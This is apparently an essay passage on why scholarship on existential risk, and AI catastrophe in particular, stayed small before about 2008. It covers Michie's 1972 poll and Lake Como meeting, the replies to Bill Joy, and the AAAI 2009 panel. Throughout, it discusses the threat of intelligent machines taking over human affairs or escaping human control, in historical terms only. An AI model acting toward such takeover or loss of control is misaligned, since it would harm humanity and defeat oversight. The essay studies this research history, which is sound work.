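In 2002 Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic work there was on existential risks, and suggested three reasons. Many of the gravest risks would come from future technologies that people had only recently begun to understand. The subject was unavoidably speculative and interdisciplinary. People also disliked thinking seriously about something so depressing.

Only the last of these is a criticism of anyone, and it is probably the weakest, because scholars write a great deal about cancer, genocide and nuclear war, which are all depressing. Yudkowsky gave a subtler version in 2008, in a passage that Bostrom later quoted. He thought extinction is so much larger than ordinary disasters that people think about it differently, and that someone who would never hurt a child might say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. That may be true of casual conversation,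 but Bostrom offered no direct evidence that this way of thinking had kept researchers away from the subject.

By 2013 Bostrom put more weight on problems of method. He wrote that the biggest existential risks do not suit "plug-and-play" scientific research, and that two theories needed to assess them were still unsettled. One is population ethics, which includes the question of how to value people who may never exist. The other is observation selection theory, which deals with evidence that people could have collected only if they had survived. For example, humanity's survival so far is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody could have observed the opposite.

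He added that many of the key concepts, including existential risk, were new, and that this "delayed start" helped explain why research was still primitive. But a missing concept can be a result of neglect as well as a cause. Sagan in 1983 and Parfit in 1984 both explained, without Bostrom's term, why extinction would be far worse than a disaster with survivors. Other scholars could have built on their arguments twenty years earlier than they did.

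Bostrom also gave an economic reason, although he applied it to action against existential risks rather than to research. Protection from extinction benefits everyone, including future generations, so even a large country receives only a small share of the benefits of the protection it pays for. The same is true of research on these risks. This explains how the research could be neglected without anyone being to blame, because too little gets done even when everyone behaves sensibly.

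Bostrom's lists omit the possibility that experts had considered the dangers and judged them remote. Physicists did this with accelerator disasters, using the argument from cosmic rays. Their literature is small, but they hadn't overlooked the question. The record for AI is more mixed.

### AI researchers in the 1970s

In 1972 Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. He asked them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered this question called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming" (Michie 1973, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, in *Nature*).

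These researchers had considered the danger, and as a group they had not dismissed it. If all 67 answered, about 30 thought the risk was at least substantial. Yet Good's 1970 article is the only work from the 1970s on Sotala and Yampolskiy's list that discusses AI catastrophe.

The poll is rough evidence. Michie did not report how many people answered the takeover question, and his summary does not define "substantial" or give a date by which the takeover might happen. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, almost all the participants expected human-level machines to take at least twenty years, so someone could have believed the risk was substantial and still left it to the next generation.

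A small group of researchers did more or less that in June 1972, at a meeting Michie organised at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a history based on archives, describes how ten men, mostly AI researchers, met there to discuss the social implications of their work. The papers Michie selected for them included Good's chapter on the intelligence explosion. The group listed risks including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, "aids for political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition in AI.

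They then put the matter off. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought it was "too early to speculate". In a signed conclusion, the group accepted that automation was having increasingly important social consequences, but they said machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and they did not call for any action.

Powell thinks it was disingenuous of these researchers to say it was too early, since they happily speculated about when machines would match human intelligence. She thinks they were also protecting their funding. The mathematician James Lighthill was preparing a review for the British government that would recommend moving money away from work like Michie's. During that time, Michie's plan for the meeting, which had at first covered only threats, grew to include benefits. The timing fits Powell's explanation, though she says only that the review might have influenced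 him. The researchers were also less inconsistent than she suggests, because someone can name a danger without having any idea what to do about it.

Michie wanted to continue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, and tried to arrange a second meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but he could not get enough money or participants. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker who had attended the first meeting, told him that the others showed "rather little support" for the study. Michie lacked interested colleagues and funding, though his attempts would also have stalled if nobody could yet study the subject. Postponement explains this episode better than ignorance or considered dismissal.

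### The replies to Bill Joy

The danger reached a wide audience in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy wrote that he had become "anxiously aware" of the dangers only in the autumn of 1998, and that his unease began the day he met Ray Kurzweil at a conference.

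Good had published his chapter on the intelligence explosion more than thirty years before that conversation. If a leading computer scientist needed a chance meeting to take such dangers seriously, other capable people had probably overlooked them too. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the website Extropy.org, instead blamed Joy for his "public show of ignorance" of earlier thinking about future technologies. Both views could be right, since the earlier work existed but a reader had to know where to look for it.

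Other replies argued that the danger was remote. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) called worries about robotics "premature". John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology, argued that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", by which they meant assuming that once somebody takes the first step, all the others are easy.

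Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar point in *Technology Review*. In extracts printed in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he wrote that faster chips would not necessarily make machines smarter, "let alone lead to self-replication". He also doubted that anyone could judge in advance which technologies to give up, since people still disagree about whether cars have been good for society.

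These replies are evidence that critics considered the concern before dismissing it, since they are public and give reasons. But the reasons are mostly about timing. Robots could not learn in 2000, which was a good reason not to expect a takeover soon, but not a reason to think they would never learn. Neither reply examined what a machine more intelligent than people would do, which was the question Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky had raised.

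Brown and Duguid's other main argument supports more research. They pointed out that people in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, until protesters, regulators and treaties slowed the technology. In their view, Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped prevent the disasters they predicted, because society acted on their warnings. Joy was now doing the same, and they thought people should be grateful to him. On this account, society is fairly safe because people study the dangers and warn about them, so the number of people doing this matters.

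Several critics disagreed with Joy about the remedy more than about the danger. He wanted scientists to give up some research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, thought such technologies were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and oversight instead, which suggests that he also saw some danger.

### The 2008–2009 panel

The best evidence that experts considered the danger and judged it remote comes from the end of the period. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel of leading researchers to examine the "myths and potential realities" of public anxieties about AI's long-term future. The panel conferred by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

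That August, the panel's chairs summarised its views in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panellists who examined these questions had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so they knew of this work. They suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were, and directing attention to shorter-term problems such as privacy and the criminal use of AI.

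This panel could support the view that the small literature reflected expert judgement, but its chairs gave almost no argument for their conclusion. They mentioned a "rationale" for scientists' comfort without explaining it, and came closest to giving one when they remarked that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. They presented their summary as an interim report, with a final one to follow. Three years later, they republished it in a book, still as the *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

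The panellists also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and for technical work on how likely the different kinds were. They would not have asked for this if they had thought the question was closed. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running project of that name back to the panel.

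In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist to the panellists. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He added that researchers had not predicted the success of deep learning, the method behind much of this progress, and that many had given up on neural networks.

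So the panel's scepticism seems to have depended heavily on a forecast of slow progress, which turned out to be wrong. That does not make the forecast unreasonable in 2009, since AI had repeatedly fallen short of expectations for fifty years. But it was a much weaker basis for dismissing a danger than the physicists' evidence from cosmic rays.

Fiction may also have played a part. Bostrom warned in 2002 that people overestimate dangers that make good stories. The panel traced much of the public's concern to novels and films about robots, and may have made the opposite mistake of dismissing a danger because it was familiar from fiction.

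### Whether anyone could have studied it

The forum post *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* gives the difficulty of the work as a major reason for the small number of papers on extinction. A student who wants to study dung beetles can take some traps, follow a professor to a national park and start collecting. Someone who wanted to study human extinction in 2019 would have found few classes, few lists of open questions and few reliable methods. The work was presumably even harder before 2008.

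For AI, this explanation is partly right. Nobody in 1995 could run experiments on systems that resembled the ones people feared, and the literature grew quickly once machine learning improved. But new institutes and donors appeared over the same years, so the timing does not show that better methods caused the growth.

A lot of the early work also needed no new methods. The arguments of Good and Omohundro, for example, required only careful thought. In a 1973 *Nature* article, Michie had already suggested both procedures for auditing computer programs and research on programs that could understand other programs. The AAAI panellists who called for technical work in 2009 evidently thought existing methods were good enough to make a start.

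A lack of methods is a less convincing explanation for the small literature on the older hazards. Agricultural scientists and ecologists in 1985 could have done far more to estimate who would survive a nuclear winter, but US agencies funded almost no research on this. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise existential risk researchers for straying from the best methods in climate science and disaster risk reduction, the study of how to limit the harm from disasters. Both fields existed before 2008, so people who wanted to study extinction could have borrowed methods from them. These methods would have helped less with AI because there were no past AI disasters to learn from.

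### Debate outside journals

Much of the discussion of AI catastrophe took place outside journals. Cordell Green, who attended the Villa Serbelloni meeting, wrote an outline of it but never published it, and Michie wrote only one sentence about the takeover question in *Nature*. Margaret Boden, a historian of AI who later sat on the AAAI panel, wrote that McCarthy had refused to join the meeting, but Powell found that he was there. If even a specialist can be wrong about who attended, a database search will not recover what the participants discussed.

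The debate that followed Joy's essay took place mostly in magazines, on websites and in lecture halls. *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, an announcement forwarded by Engelbart (2000), describes a free public symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Joy, Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were among the main speakers, and the sponsors included Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, the speakers disagreed about how soon intelligent machines would arrive and how dangerous self-replicating ones would be. Douglas Hofstadter, the organiser, admitted that he had not invited any serious sceptics.

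An afternoon like this shows that academics knew about the subject and found it interesting, but few of the speakers seem to have gone on to study the danger. Publication outside journals explains why Scopus has so little on AI catastrophe, but even counts that include web essays and reports come to only a few dozen works.

### Objections to counting papers at all

Popular Science objected to the dung beetle comparison on the grounds that any topic will attract scholars. Extinction did attract Leslie and Bostrom, but a topic can still attract too few scholars, or attract them too late. If scholars mostly follow their curiosity, the number of papers on a topic reflects how appealing and convenient it is to study, and is weak evidence of its importance. That weakens the comparison as evidence that academics had weighed the two subjects and preferred beetles. It also supports Bostrom's complaint,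 because scholars guided by curiosity and convenience could easily leave an important subject almost unstudied.

The forum author had a stronger objection, that paper counts do not measure total effort. Diplomats who negotiate arms treaties and officials who prepare for epidemics rarely publish papers, but they may do more to prevent extinction than anyone writing about it. For nuclear war, this is a good reason not to infer neglect from a paper count. Defenders can reply that such people are mostly trying to prevent disasters of any size, and have little reason to ask whether anyone would survive the worst ones. For AI, they can reply more simply that only a handful of people were working on the danger in 2007, whether or not they published.

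A commentary printed with the AAAI report in 2012 dismissed the worry about neglect for another reason. Its author wrote that "No one need cry in the wilderness for help", because more and more people would become involved over time, "mostly for happy reasons". More people did become involved, but those who came for happy reasons mostly wanted to build intelligent machines, and growth in their number doesn't guarantee that more people will study the risks.

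A final objection is that people with different values disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Someone who would be content with that future has no reason to regret the shortage of papers about it. Bostrom's largest estimates of the stakes also depend on adding up the value of all possible future lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes this approach.

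But extinction would also kill everyone alive, which is terrible on nearly any moral view. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk is very important under many other theories as well. Cremer and Kemp reject much of his ethics, yet they call the growth of academic work on human extinction "commendable and overdue".
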